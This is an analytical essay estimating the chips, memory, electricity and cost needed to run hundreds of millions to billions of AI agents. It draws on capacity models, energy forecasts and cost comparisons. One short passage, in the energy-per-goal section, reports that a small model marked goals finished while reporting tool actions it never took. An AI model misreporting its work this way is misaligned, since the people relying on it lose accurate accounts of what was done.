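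In smaller runs of the same system on four chips, a step took 20 seconds with 100 agents, 50 seconds with 1,000 and 15 minutes with 10,000. The first tenfold increase in agents made a step take 2.5 times as long, probably because the chips had spare capacity, and the second made it take 18 times as long.

Most simulated agents are waiting at any given moment, and *ScaleSim* (2026) used this to run 500 agents on a single H100 with a 7-billion-parameter model. About 20% were active at a time, and the chip's memory held data for at most 125. At the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, the 500 agents would average 1.4 watts each.

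Simulations of larger populations usually make most decisions without calling the language model. *GenWorld* (2026), another city simulator, calculates that 200,000 residents who each make a decision every 15 minutes would need about 19 million model calls per simulated day. It gives a time of 0.5 to 2 seconds for one call to a small local model, so a single machine making the calls one at a time would take 111 to 444 days. GenWorld instead prepares the decisions in advance and stores them in a table, where each lookup takes about a millionth of a second.

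*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to simulate how opinions spread. For each topic, a language model worked through about 400,000 interactions between an influential person and a follower, and the researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate its answers. The billion agents shared 10,000 profiles and each held one of three opinions, so there were 900 million possible combinations of influential person and follower. The researchers stored the smaller model's answer for each combination, so the simulation needed only one look-up per interaction.

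The researchers call direct use of a language model at this scale infeasible. Given the size of the network and the 100 rounds they ran, the simulation involved at most about 3 billion interactions, so the look-up table reduced the number of model calls by a factor of up to 7,500. Three billion calls is a lot for a research group, but GitHub Copilot's coding agent made 761 million in a single week. The saving also came with some loss of accuracy. On one topic, the share of interactions that changed someone's mind differed by 8.6 percentage points between the small model and the original.

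*Persona Simulation Scales to 500 Million Households* (Voss, 2026) describes a more recent simulation of household finances, from the University of Hong Kong. It tracked 12 million agents over 24 simulated months in under four hours, which is at least 20,000 monthly updates per second.

These savings depend on agents being interchangeable, as when two simulated people with the same profile and opinion share an answer. Persistent agents with different inboxes can't do this. Simulated agents also process little text, even when each one calls a model. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulated societies of about 16 agents, each using about 5,560 tokens per step. At one step an hour, that would be about 133,000 tokens a day per agent, less than half of what the example agent uses at a 1% duty cycle. A simulation with a billion agents is therefore a poor guide to the power that a billion persistent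 agents would need.

### Average and peak load

Average draw determines how much electricity a population uses in a year, but peak draw determines how many chips and how much grid capacity it needs. A billion agents that each work one eight-hour shift a day average 23 GW. The peak is also 23 GW if their shifts are spread evenly around the clock, but it rises to 69 GW if they all work at the same time, as high as if they never idled.

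Real demand would probably fall in between. If it rises and falls smoothly, with the same four- to fivefold daily swing as Copilot's traffic, the peak would be about 1.6 times the average, or roughly 38 GW for these agents.

In a large population, chance alone hardly changes the share of agents active at once. If N agents are each active a fraction d of the time, independently of one another, the number active at any moment averages N × d, with a standard deviation of √(N × d × (1 − d)). For Cloudflare's 10,000 agents, each active 1% of the time, that is 100 active agents, give or take 10, so a provider needs noticeable reserve capacity. For a billion agents, each active 5% of the time, it is 50 million, give or take about 7,000.

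Large peaks come from causes that many agents share, such as office hours, breaking news or timers set to the same minute. If every agent ran a one-minute check exactly on the hour and half-hour, the load from those checks would peak at 30 times its average. Staggering the timers would remove that peak without making the checks less frequent.

The number of installed chips limits peak power use. When demand exceeds capacity, agents wait or the provider rejects their requests, and power use stops rising. At quiet times, idle servers still draw some power. Electricity demand therefore varies less than token demand, and the provider's main cost of meeting the peak is buying chips that sit idle for part of the day.

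### Which inputs matter most

The number of agents affects total power draw more than any other input, but it is a choice of scenario. The other inputs are uncertain even for a fixed population. The table starts with a billion agents working one shift a day, which draw 23 GW, and varies one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Average draw | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty cycle | 1% to 100% | 0.7–69 GW | 100 |
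| Tokens per busy hour | 0.9 to 19 million | 16–350 GW | 22 |
| Energy per million tokens | 20 to 100 Wh | 8–42 GW | 5 |
| Idle capacity | none to 31% extra | 23–30 GW | 1.3 |

If the labour model's 1,680 Wh were right, average power demand would be 700 GW, and energy per token would matter almost as much as the duty cycle. The yearly bill depends on price instead, and the share of input read from cache can affect it more than the choice of model.

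Multiplying all the ratios in the table gives a range of about 14,000 to 1, but the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes in the same direction. If they vary independently, a better estimate comes from adding the squares of the ratios' logarithms and taking the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined range. That range is about 320 to 1.

Most of that range comes from two inputs, the duty cycle and tokens per busy hour. Together they determine tokens per day, which providers already count, so they don't need to be estimated separately. Measured averages run from 2 million tokens a day for a typical Copilot user to 57 million for Hausfather. Using this range instead of the two separate ones reduces the combined uncertainty to about 40 to 1. At 55 Wh per million tokens, a billion agents would draw between 5 and 131 GW.

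## Checking the estimate against the chips and power that exist

The Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could run very roughly 190 to 450 million example agents around the clock, if the agents used a model the size of Kimi K2.6 and the chips did nothing else. A billion such agents would need 69 GW, more than the 55 GW that the world's data centres drew on average in 2025. In the near term, memory seems likely to run short first, and electricity soon after.

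### How many tokens the chips can serve

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world's Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. It counted 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million newer GB300 chips, in racks of 72. Together, these chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

The calculation rests on a simplification: each stage of a model call takes as long as the slower of two jobs, doing the arithmetic or moving data to and from memory. Suppose B users share a GB200 rack, and each sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The rack then needs about:

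- B milliseconds of arithmetic to read the input (prefill)
- 0.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic to write the output (decode)
- 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds to move data, almost all of it during decode.

The 869 milliseconds are for fetching the weights, which all users share, and the rest of the data movement is each user's stored results.

Prefill leaves the memory mostly idle and decode leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, so providers overlap them. While the rack writes one batch's answers, it starts reading the next batch's input. A full cycle then takes

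time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

With 100 users, moving data takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 150, so the rack produces about 109,000 output tokens per second. The two times become equal at about 870 users, when output reaches 667,000 tokens per second. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users slows everyone down without increasing total output. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the times become equal at 130 users, because the arithmetic needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the number of tokens.

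Epoch AI also included speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. After this and some refinements, the theoretical figure for a rack was a little over 600,000 tokens per second.

Real servers are slower than their chips' rated speeds imply. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's core design, and adjusted three values to fit them. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and lost 5 milliseconds per token to other delays. Using these values lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens per second.

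Before the correction, the theory overestimated the benchmark speeds fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. The fastest runs used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the worldwide totals extrapolate beyond the data.

### How many example agents that makes

An example agent that never idles uses 30 million tokens a day, or 347 per second. The last column shows Epoch AI's capacity figures divided by this rate, with input and output tokens added together.

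| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second | Example agents that never idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 520 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 450 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 190 million |

Output capacity falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom, but total capacity falls less than threefold. Most of the drop in output occurs because the model has to read more for each token it writes. The example agent's context averages 109,000 tokens, so 190 million is the better match. The 450 million figure would suit agents that do the same amount of reading in many short calls, for instance by handing work to subagents.

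Both numbers leave out savings from caching. Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange and assumed the chips process all of its input, whereas the example agent gets about 96% of its input from the cache. Epoch AI's hardware figures allow a rough estimate of how large the savings could be.

A 109,000-token context takes up about 3.8 gigabytes. An agent that never idles writes 1.4 tokens per second on average, and the chips read the whole context for each token, so each agent requires 5.3 gigabytes of reads per second. At 30% of its rated memory speed, a rack can read about 173,000 gigabytes per second, enough for about 32,000 agents. The 48,000 racks could therefore serve about 1.5 billion agents, eight times as many as without caching.

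However, after storing the weights, those racks have enough fast memory for only about 200 million of the 1.5 billion contexts. The rest would have to be kept in slower storage between calls. SemiAnalysis describes moving stored results to ordinary memory or solid-state drives as a normal part of serving agents. This should be feasible for the example agent, which needs the chips for only about 13 seconds every five minutes if they write 35 tokens per second. But 1.5 billion contexts would fill about 5.7 exabytes (5.7 billion gigabytes), seven times the fast memory in all the racks.

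Larger models, however, lower the estimate. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 when Epoch AI wrote, while OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost and that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross margin. If both guesses are right, GPT-5.5 costs 3.75 times as much to serve, and the same chips could run only 50 to 120 million example agents on it, again without caching.

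The count also omits every chip that isn't Blackwell, including Google's accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces those accelerators, shipped as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, double the previous quarter. If the other 60% of the world's computing power in late 2025 had served agents equally well, the range would have been about 470 million to 1.1 billion. That range is probably too high, because older chips are probably worse at this work.

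### Growth in capacity

The capacity to serve agents has since grown faster than the chips' arithmetic capacity. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to serve agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity at 8-bit precision rose 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Li's measure draws on an index that compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic speed (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li, 2026).

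That is faster than the 3.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI had expected in May. If the Blackwell estimate grew at the newer rate for a year, it would rise from 190–450 million to 0.9–2.1 billion by late 2026. This is only a rough guide, because Li's index covers a different mix of chips and uses a different model of capacity.

Much of that capacity is unavailable to agents because developers also use chips for training and experiments. Li and Bye conservatively assume that 20% of computing power serves paying customers. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models. At those shares, the capacity could run 170 million to 900 million example agents in late 2026, without caching.

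Continued growth at this pace depends on chip production. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it grew about sixfold a year during the surge of 2023. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Spending may also become a constraint. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and expects that building much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

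### Demand is smaller but growing faster

Current use is far below these capacities. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers, or about 5 billion per second, which is what 15 million example agents would use if they never idled. Google alone accounted for 1.2 billion tokens per second, enough for 3.5 million of these agents.

Epoch AI also extrapolated from the heaviest users. Of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47% used AI daily in mid-2025, according to a survey. If each of those 14 million used as many tokens as Meta's average employee, they would need as much capacity as 11 million example agents. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At $1 per million, that buys 300 million tokens a day, ten times what an example agent uses. If all 14 million engineers used that many, they would need as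 much capacity as 140 million agents. Average spending is presumably much lower, though, because the $300 is an allowance.

Epoch AI concluded that the chips would struggle to meet the upper end of this demand with 128,000-token contexts. But it compared only output tokens, and it used a 25-to-1 ratio of input to output, about a tenth of the ratio in agents' logs. Supply looks less tight when all tokens are counted, because demand is then equivalent to 11 to 140 million example agents and the chips could run 190 million.

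The case for a shortage rests more on growth. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, faster than even the 4.6-fold growth in capacity. If 20% to 44% of the Blackwell chips of late 2025 were available to run models, they could support about 40 to 200 million example agents, roughly 2.5 to 13 times current use. At these growth rates, demand would catch up with capacity in about one to three years, between 2027 and 2029.

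Capacity for the largest models could run short sooner. Today's token totals include a lot of work on small models, which may not need such capable hardware, but use also peaks during office hours, when some providers already ration access. Agents account for a growing share of the total. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, though much of the agents' share was text they were rereading.

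### Why other counts give different answers

Published estimates of how many agents the hardware could run range from about 100,000 to 22 billion. The estimates cover different sets of chips, but they differ even more in how they define one agent.

Li and Bye calculated how many GB300-class chips could be equipped with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips, projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Agents running on the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent running nonstop works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, that is about 33 to 167 million agents.

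These agents are much busier than the example agent. Li and Bye calculate that using 20% of the hardware to serve customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing the lowest revenue by the highest number of agents still gives about $78,000 per agent, seven times the example agent's $11,000. A coding agent that worked without pause at the pace recorded in *TraceLab* would cost about $164,000 a year at $1 per million tokens. Li and Bye's agents seem to work nonstop like this, and the same hardware could run many more agents like the example.

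Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI alone could deploy 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. The calculation began with the number of tokens GPT-5 produced in a day. OpenAI's chips for running models could do about 10²⁵ operations a day, and each token probably took 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on ChatGPT's message count, was about 20 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion.

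The number of workers that represents depends on how many tokens make up a day's work. A person thinking at 380 words per minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that took people an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The final figure of 7 million combines both approaches.

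The 19 trillion tokens cover 1.9 million of the example agent's eight-hour shifts if they include everything the model reads, but 475 million if they are all output, because the agent writes only 40,000 tokens per shift. That difference alone spans most of Epoch AI's interval.

An older method divides computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, often 10¹⁵ operations per second. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would then equal about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though 7 million is only about 60 times as large. The brain figure is very uncertain, and at 10¹⁴ operations per second the count would be ten times higher. The method is also of little use for estimating current agents' consumption, which depends on how much text they read.

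Some forecasts of the first human-level AI systems estimate how many copies could run on the chips that trained them. For example, if GPT-4's training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, the chips could do about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 10¹² operations per token, they could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies that each write 10 tokens per second. For future models, such calculations give from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of copies.

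Critics object that the training cluster is the wrong set of chips to count. They argue that a company whose agents could do most remote jobs would earn enough to outbid other customers for rented computing power, so its agents could soon run on much of the world's hardware. Those who defend counting the training cluster reply that long contracts tie up much of that hardware and that a government might keep such a model on its own machines. The objection seems right for ordinary commercial agents, which already run on chips in many companies' data centres. The training cluster is more relevant to the first weeks after a breakthrough, or to a model that its developer keeps secret.

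The highest count comes from Barclays. In March 2025, its analysts expected about 16 million accelerators to be online that year, with 20% potentially available for agents. They estimated these could support 1.5 to 22 billion agents, according to *Does U.S. have enough AI capacity for agents?* (2025). The low end assumes models that need more compute, such as OpenAI's o1, and the high end assumes models that need less, such as DeepSeek R1.

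Barclays' numbers work out to about 470 to 6,900 agents per accelerator. In Epoch AI's long-context case, a Blackwell chip handles about 19,000 tokens per second. With 470 agents sharing the chip, each would get about 3.5 million tokens a day, enough to run the example agent at a duty cycle of about 12%. With 6,900 agents, each would get about 240,000 tokens, enough for a duty cycle of about 0.8%. Most accelerators in 2025 were slower than Blackwell chips, so each agent's actual share would have been smaller. Billions of agents are therefore plausible if they spend most of their time on standby, but not if they work all day.

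| Estimate | Chips counted | What counts as one agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example agents on Kimi K2.6 | Blackwell chips, end of 2025 | 30 million tokens a day | 190–450 million |
| Li and Bye, top models | Chips built with 2025–27 memory | A session that never pauses | 33–167 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | The same | 1.9 billion |
| Epoch AI, digital workers | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | Tokens for a human workday | 7 million (0.4–300 million) |
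| Brain comparison | The same | 10¹⁵ operations per second | 116,000 |
| Training cluster | Chips that trained GPT-4 | 10 output tokens per second | 300,000 |
| Barclays | 20% of 16 million accelerators | Light use of a cheap or expensive model | 1.5–22 billion |

### Whether 69 watts fits the hardware

The capacity model also provides a check on the energy estimate that doesn't rely on usage logs. If each of the 48,000 Blackwell racks draws 130 kilowatts, a typical rating for such systems, and the PUE is 1.2, the fleet draws about 7.5 GW. Divided among 190 to 450 million example agents, that is 17 to 40 watts each, or 13 to 32 Wh per million tokens. The log-based estimate was higher, at 69 watts per agent and 55 Wh per million tokens.

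Much of the difference could come from model size. If a model like GPT-5.5 takes 3.75 times as much hardware to serve, the result rises to 62–150 watts per agent, or 50–120 Wh per million tokens. The estimate of 55 Wh is near the low end of that range.

Caching would considerably reduce the power per agent. If the fleet could serve 1.5 billion agents on Kimi K2.6, each would draw only 5 watts, or about 19 on a model like GPT-5.5. Idle machines would raise the figure, since the calculation assumes that every rack is fully busy. An estimate of 69 watts seems fair for today's mix of large models and older chips, but perhaps high for the newest hardware. This check supports a range of 100 to 200 Wh per million tokens less strongly than the labour-based model did.

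Artificial Analysis has developed a more direct test. It replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a system to find how many agents the system can run at once while meeting set speed targets. The main score is the number of agents per megawatt of measured power. At 69 watts each, a megawatt would support about 14,500 of the example agents. The benchmark's results won't be directly comparable with that figure, because the recorded coding agents are probably busier than the example agent, but they could be converted using the number of tokens processed during each test.

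### Electricity totals and forecasts

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world electricity demand that year. These totals equal average power draws of 55 GW and 108 GW.

AI accounts for much of the growth in data centres' electricity use. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, consumption by all data centres rose 17% that year, and the agency expects consumption by AI-focused sites to triple by 2030. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a summary of the IEA's findings by the Italian telecoms company Gruppo TIM, gives the 2025 increase for AI-focused sites as 50%.

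Those growth rates put an upper limit on AI's share. A 17% rise to 485 TWh is an increase of about 70 TWh. If electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50%, the increase was a third of what they used in 2025. As long as other data centres' use didn't fall, that increase was at most the whole 70 TWh, so AI-focused sites used no more than about 210 TWh in 2025, an average of 24 GW. Tripling that would give at most 630 TWh, or 72 GW, in 2030.

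Power capacity is somewhat higher than average use because machines don't always run at full power and operators kept adding them during the year. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's AI power capacity was comparable to New York State's peak demand of roughly 30 GW.

| Example agents | Average draw | Share of all data centres, 2025 | Compared with AI ceiling, 2025 | Compared with AI ceiling, 2030 |
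|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million, never idle | 6.9 GW | 12% | 29% | 10% |
| 1 billion, one shift a day | 23 GW | 41% | 95% | 32% |
| 1 billion, never idle | 69 GW | 124% | 290% | 95% |

A hundred million agents that never idled would be a large but manageable load. A billion would take nearly all the electricity that AI-focused sites could use in 2030, leaving almost nothing for training, chatbots or video. If better efficiency halved the example agent's power draw twice by 2030, to about 17 watts, a billion agents would need about 17 GW, less than a quarter of what those sites could use.

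### Do the forecasts include agents?

The IEA names agents as an energy-intensive use that is becoming more common, but its projection doesn't seem to depend on how many agents there are. It describes data centre growth as sensitive to market sentiment, expected returns on investment and financing conditions. The IEA's full report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh), covers financial markets, public policy and physical bottlenecks in its discussion of the demand outlook. All of these affect how many data centres companies build, regardless of what the machines are used for.

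The projection has also hardly changed while agents have spread. *The IEA Weighs in*, a review of the report, points out that the IEA's figure for 2030 rose only from 945 TWh in its 2025 report to 950 TWh in its 2026 report. The additional 5 TWh would power about 8 million example agents that never idle. Faster efficiency gains could have offset a much larger increase in expected use, so the small revision doesn't prove that the IEA ignored agents.

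A forecast based on construction can still be useful as a limit on how many agents could run. Agents can't use more power than the installed machines draw, so their consumption is already part of the total. Adding 69 GW for a billion agents to the IEA's 108 GW would count much of the same electricity twice. If all the projected growth of 53 GW went to example agents at today's efficiency, it would support about 770 million that never idle, or 2.3 billion working one shift a day.

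Such a forecast can't show whether demand from agents will cause companies to build more. If owners were willing to pay for billions of busy agents, expected returns would rise and companies would build more. The IEA describes its outlook as near-term bottlenecks with longer-term upside, which allows for this possibility.

### What runs short first

Arithmetic speed seems the least likely limit for agents with long contexts. With good caching, the Blackwell racks would run out of fast memory to store contexts long before their arithmetic units were fully used. Memory also limits how many accelerators manufacturers can make. Li and Bye based their count on HBM shipments because they consider HBM the bottleneck in producing AI hardware. Moving stored contexts to ordinary memory reduces demand for HBM but increases demand for other chips that are already scarce. Downing reports that agents'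 caches could worsen the shortage of computer memory.

Providers can save memory by storing fewer contexts and recomputing the rest, which uses more arithmetic and energy. They can also shorten contexts or shrink the stored results, which saves both memory and energy. A memory shortage would therefore make agents more expensive, and perhaps leave them with less context, before it stopped anyone from running them.

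Electricity becomes the tighter limit if chip production keeps growing at its recent pace. Arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year Li measured. If chips do twice as much per joule every two years, efficiency improves about 1.4-fold a year, so powering 2.6 times the capacity takes about 1.8 times the electricity. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 1.5-fold in 2025, and tripling by 2030 means growth of only about 1.25-fold a year. If their use grew 1.8-fold a year from the 2025 ceiling of 24 GW, these sites would pass the 2030 ceiling of 72 GW in 2027.

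The two trends can't both continue. Either chip sales will slow sharply, the IEA's projection is much too low, or a growing number of chips will sit unused for lack of powered buildings. Li and Bye raise the last possibility, cautioning that data centre construction could delay the hardware they count.

Data centres would use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, so the world has enough for this. The difficulty is delivering hundreds of megawatts to one site quickly. According to the engineering institution IET, the 140 data centre schemes proposed in Britain could need a total of 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Developers will presumably abandon many of these proposals, but the grid operator can't know in advance which ones, so a sound project may have to wait behind speculative ones.

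Some developers are considering generating their own power on site, and Spencer and Singh expect new natural gas capacity to help meet rising demand. An on-site plant can let a data centre open before its grid connection is ready. But a site without a connection has to cover its own peaks and breakdowns, so it needs more generating capacity than its average load. The extra would be mostly spare generators if the agents worked evenly around the clock, but if they all worked the same eight hours, the plant's capacity would have to be at least three times their average load.

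## Judging whether cost limits deployment

Chips and power limit how many agents can run, but owners will stop adding agents sooner if the work isn't worth what it costs. Tokens are only part of that cost, because some attempts fail and someone usually has to check the results. An agent is worth running if

value of an accepted result > (tokens + tools + checking) ÷ success rate

where the three costs are for a single attempt. By this test, token prices usually matter less than failed attempts and the human time spent checking, though they strongly affect which model an owner chooses.

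### The cost of an accepted result

Suppose each attempt at a task takes the example agent one eight-hour shift. The tokens cost $10 at $1 per million, and a sandbox and web searches add about $1.50. An engineer then spends half an hour checking the result, at $120 an hour.

| Cost per accepted result | 50% success rate | 90% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $20 | $11 |
| Tools | $3 | $2 |
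| Checking | $120 | $67 |
| Total | $143 | $79 |

If the result is worth $100, the agent is worth running at a 90% success rate but not at 50%. Even if tokens were free, the total cost at 50% would be $123.

Automatic checks help much more. If software tests reject every failed attempt and the engineer reviews only the one that passes, the totals fall to $83 for an agent that fails half the time and only slightly less, $73, for one that rarely fails.

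The formula also works for an owner who tries the agent once and gives the task to a person if it fails. The owner avoids paying the person only when the agent succeeds, so the break-even point is the same. This matters because retries often don't help. A model that has failed a task is more likely than average to fail it again, since the task is probably one of the harder ones.

The totals leave out the cost of mistakes that the engineer misses. If one in twenty accepted results is wrong and fixing it costs $1,000, the average cost per accepted result rises by $50, which is more than the tokens cost in either column.

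### An agent that mostly waits

Most of the cost of an agent that watches an inbox comes from checks that find nothing. Suppose it checks every half hour and finds something useful once a week. A week of checks costs from about 14 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5 to at least $266 on Claude Fable 5.2, depending on the model, context and cache. Keeping a 4-gigabyte sandbox running all week would add $60.

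False alarms can cost more than the cheapest of these setups. If 1% of the week's 336 checks raise a false alarm and each takes the owner two minutes to dismiss, the lost time costs about $13 at the engineer's rate, nearly 100 times the Haiku token bill. A better model could therefore be worth its higher price if it raised fewer false alarms. An agent that costs little while idle and rarely interrupts its owner could be worthwhile even for small tasks.

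### Energy per successful goal

The same reasoning applies to electricity. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) divides the total energy used in all attempts at a set of goals, including failures, by the number of goals that end in a correct answer. The study measured energy use on 11,621 goals with eight models. For goals that a single model call could attempt, it compared that call with an agent that plans, uses tools and retries after errors.

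The agent uses less energy per correct answer only if

agent's success rate > energy ratio × single call's success rate

where the energy ratio is the agent's energy per goal divided by the single call's. If the agent uses ten times as much energy, it can't win unless the single call fails more than 90% of the time.

In all 41 comparisons where the agent and a single call each succeeded at least ten times, the agent used 1.84 to 51.21 times as much energy per correct answer. In 40 of them, the agent would have used more energy per correct answer even if all its answers had been correct. On one maths word problem, the single call used 142 joules and the agent used 853, because it made four calls to reach the same answer.

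The exception was an exact calculation that the models rarely got right without help. With Mistral 7B, the single call got 3 of 30 right. The agent passed the sum to a calculator and used only 4% as much energy per correct answer as the single call.

When researchers forced some attempts at reasoning goals to time out, each failed attempt added 91% to 108% of the energy of a goal that succeeded on the first attempt, while energy per call changed by less than 15%. A provider that reports only energy per call would therefore omit nearly all the energy used by retries. If the example agent's failed shifts also use about as much energy as its successful ones, its 0.55 kWh per shift becomes 1.1 kWh per accepted result at a 50% success rate and 0.61 kWh at 90%.

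An agent can finish a job without doing it correctly. On a test that required several tool calls, the model Granite 8B finished every goal but solved none. In the goals that researchers inspected, it had written its tool calls as plain text or reported actions it never took. It used less energy per finished goal than two models that solved more than three quarters of theirs.

The models in these tests were small, the servers handled one goal at a time, and the agents never checked their own answers. The ratios are therefore a poor guide to frontier agents on busy servers. The comparisons also don't cover goals that require an agent, such as updating a database. They are most relevant to routine steps, such as sorting an email, where one model call may be enough.

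Adding more agents also often brings little benefit for the extra energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared single queries with teams of agents on five software tasks. The teams used 6.36 times as much energy on average, but the single queries were more accurate on average for four of the five tasks. The exception was finding security flaws, where the teams did best.

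### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially, but this would matter less for deployment if the cost of reaching them grew even faster.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that cost might limit deployment. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of doing a task at the model's time horizon, divided by the hours the task would take a person. He estimated this cost from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending on tokens.

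At their cheapest, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. They cost far more closer to their limits, where Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

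Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would make practical use of agents fall increasingly behind METR's horizons. He also pointed out that the chart covers few models and that METR's estimates of the OpenAI prices might be several times too high.

Critics went back to METR's records of individual runs and found that token costs hadn't risen relative to human costs across successive models. For each model, they took successful runs on tasks close to its time horizon and compared the token cost with what a person would cost for the same task. The ratio was about 3%. When they capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months.

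Ord's method finds the spending limit per task that a model needs to reach a given time horizon, while the critics measure what a typical successful run costs. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but it needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Successes on much longer tasks help raise the horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for them too. Ord's method divides that limit by the horizon, which is shorter than those tasks, and so overstates the hourly cost.

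The critics' figure leaves out failed runs, which the owner also pays for. If half of GPT-5's runs failed and each failure cost $10, a success would cost about $11. That is about 6% of the $180 an engineer would cost for the same task, which takes a person an hour and a half. The critics therefore seem right that token costs were well below human costs, though Ord's method is useful for deciding how much an agent may spend before it has to stop.

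Neither analysis includes models from late 2026. The financial analysts' workflows that SemiAnalysis described earlier in the year cost about $1 to $4 per hour of human work, which is 1% to 3% of the engineer's rate and in line with the critics' ratio. These workflows suit agents well, so their low cost doesn't rule out rising costs on the hardest work.

Tasks much longer than a model's horizon can still be uneconomical. In a simple model with a constant chance of failure per hour of work,

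success rate = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

An agent with a five-hour horizon, about the best available in late 2025, would complete a 40-hour task once in 256 attempts. If each attempt took five of the example agent's shifts, an accepted result would cost about $14,700 in tokens and tools and $15,400 in checking, compared with $4,800 for a person to do the job. A 13-fold fall in token prices would remove most of the token and tool cost but would not reduce the cost of checking.

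Splitting the work into ten four-hour parts would reduce the total to about $1,100 if an engineer could check each part separately in half an hour. With a 40-hour horizon, the undivided task would take two attempts on average and cost about $235. For jobs of this length, longer horizons and better ways of dividing work therefore matter more than cheaper tokens.

### Usage limits and chip rents

Providers have often responded to shortages by limiting use instead of raising prices. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, some heavy Claude users reached their five-hour limits within 20 minutes in late March 2026. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster during peak hours. OpenAI began shutting down its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding agent each week rose to four million.

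In the same article, AI policy researcher Lennart Heim suggests that providers prefer limits for now because limits let everyone keep some access, but he expects prices to rise eventually.

Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, explains that one Claude Code usage limit covers a rolling five-hour window and another, in place since August 2025, covers the whole week. An agent that works steadily day and night could stay within every five-hour limit and still use up its weekly allowance.

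In May 2026, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limit and temporarily raised the weekly one by 50%. Vonk reports that Anthropic extended the temporary increase in August while warning that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic then permanently set the weekly limit at 25% above its original level from 14 September, 17% below the summer level.

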